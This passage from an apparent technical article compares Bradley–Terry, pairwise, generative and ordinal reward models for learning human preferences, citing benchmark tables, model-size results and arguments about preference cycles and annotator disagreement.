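| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The three models' average scores differ by little more than a point, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ by up to 11 points. The Bradley–Terry model was the best of the three at predicting people's choices. If cycles were important in those choices, the pairwise model should have had an advantage in predicting them. The generative model's lead comes largely from RMB, whose labels come mainly from GPT-4, so the lead may partly reflect agreement between two generative judges.

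In a more controlled comparison from the ordinal paper, replacing its loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. In another test, 7-billion-parameter models learned to judge role-playing conversations from about 31,000 examples, and then from a mixture with an equal number of general comparisons.

| Training loss | Role-play data only | With general data added |
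|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |

The ordinal model gained 3.8 points from the additional data, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gained 2.8. But adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss removed nearly all of the difference, and two dataset sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Evidence on model size is no stronger. Excluding RewardBench, the ordinal models averaged 64.6 at 7 billion parameters, 67.0 at 14 billion, 68.5 at 32 billion and 67.6 at 72 billion. The paper attributes the drop at 72 billion to an unusually strong 32-billion-parameter starting model. It does not report results for Bradley–Terry models at all four sizes, so these figures can't show which method benefits more from scale. No study seems to have fitted scaling laws to both Bradley–Terry and an alternative on the same human comparisons.

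### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Even if strong cycles exist, they may be too rare to affect a scaling curve. If 5% of triples had the 70% cycle and the rest followed Bradley–Terry exactly, misspecification would raise the average loss by 0.004, less than half the sampling error on a test set of 2,000 comparisons.

A simple Bradley–Terry model can also match language-model judges, whose preferences can form cycles. Jahan and colleagues scored pairs of answers on nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence, and fitted a logistic regression to the score differences, which is a Bradley–Terry model with nine features. It predicted 68% of human preferences, the same as Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4, while GPT-4o predicted 69%.

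The practical argument for Bradley–Terry is that developers mostly need a good ranking, and one score per response provides it with little computation. Order consistency is a weaker justification for using these scores in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the gaps between them.

Order consistency also assumes that a correct order exists. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a true score and that annotators choose the better response more often than not. When 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B because they want different things, the developer has to decide whose preferences should count, however accurate the preference model is.
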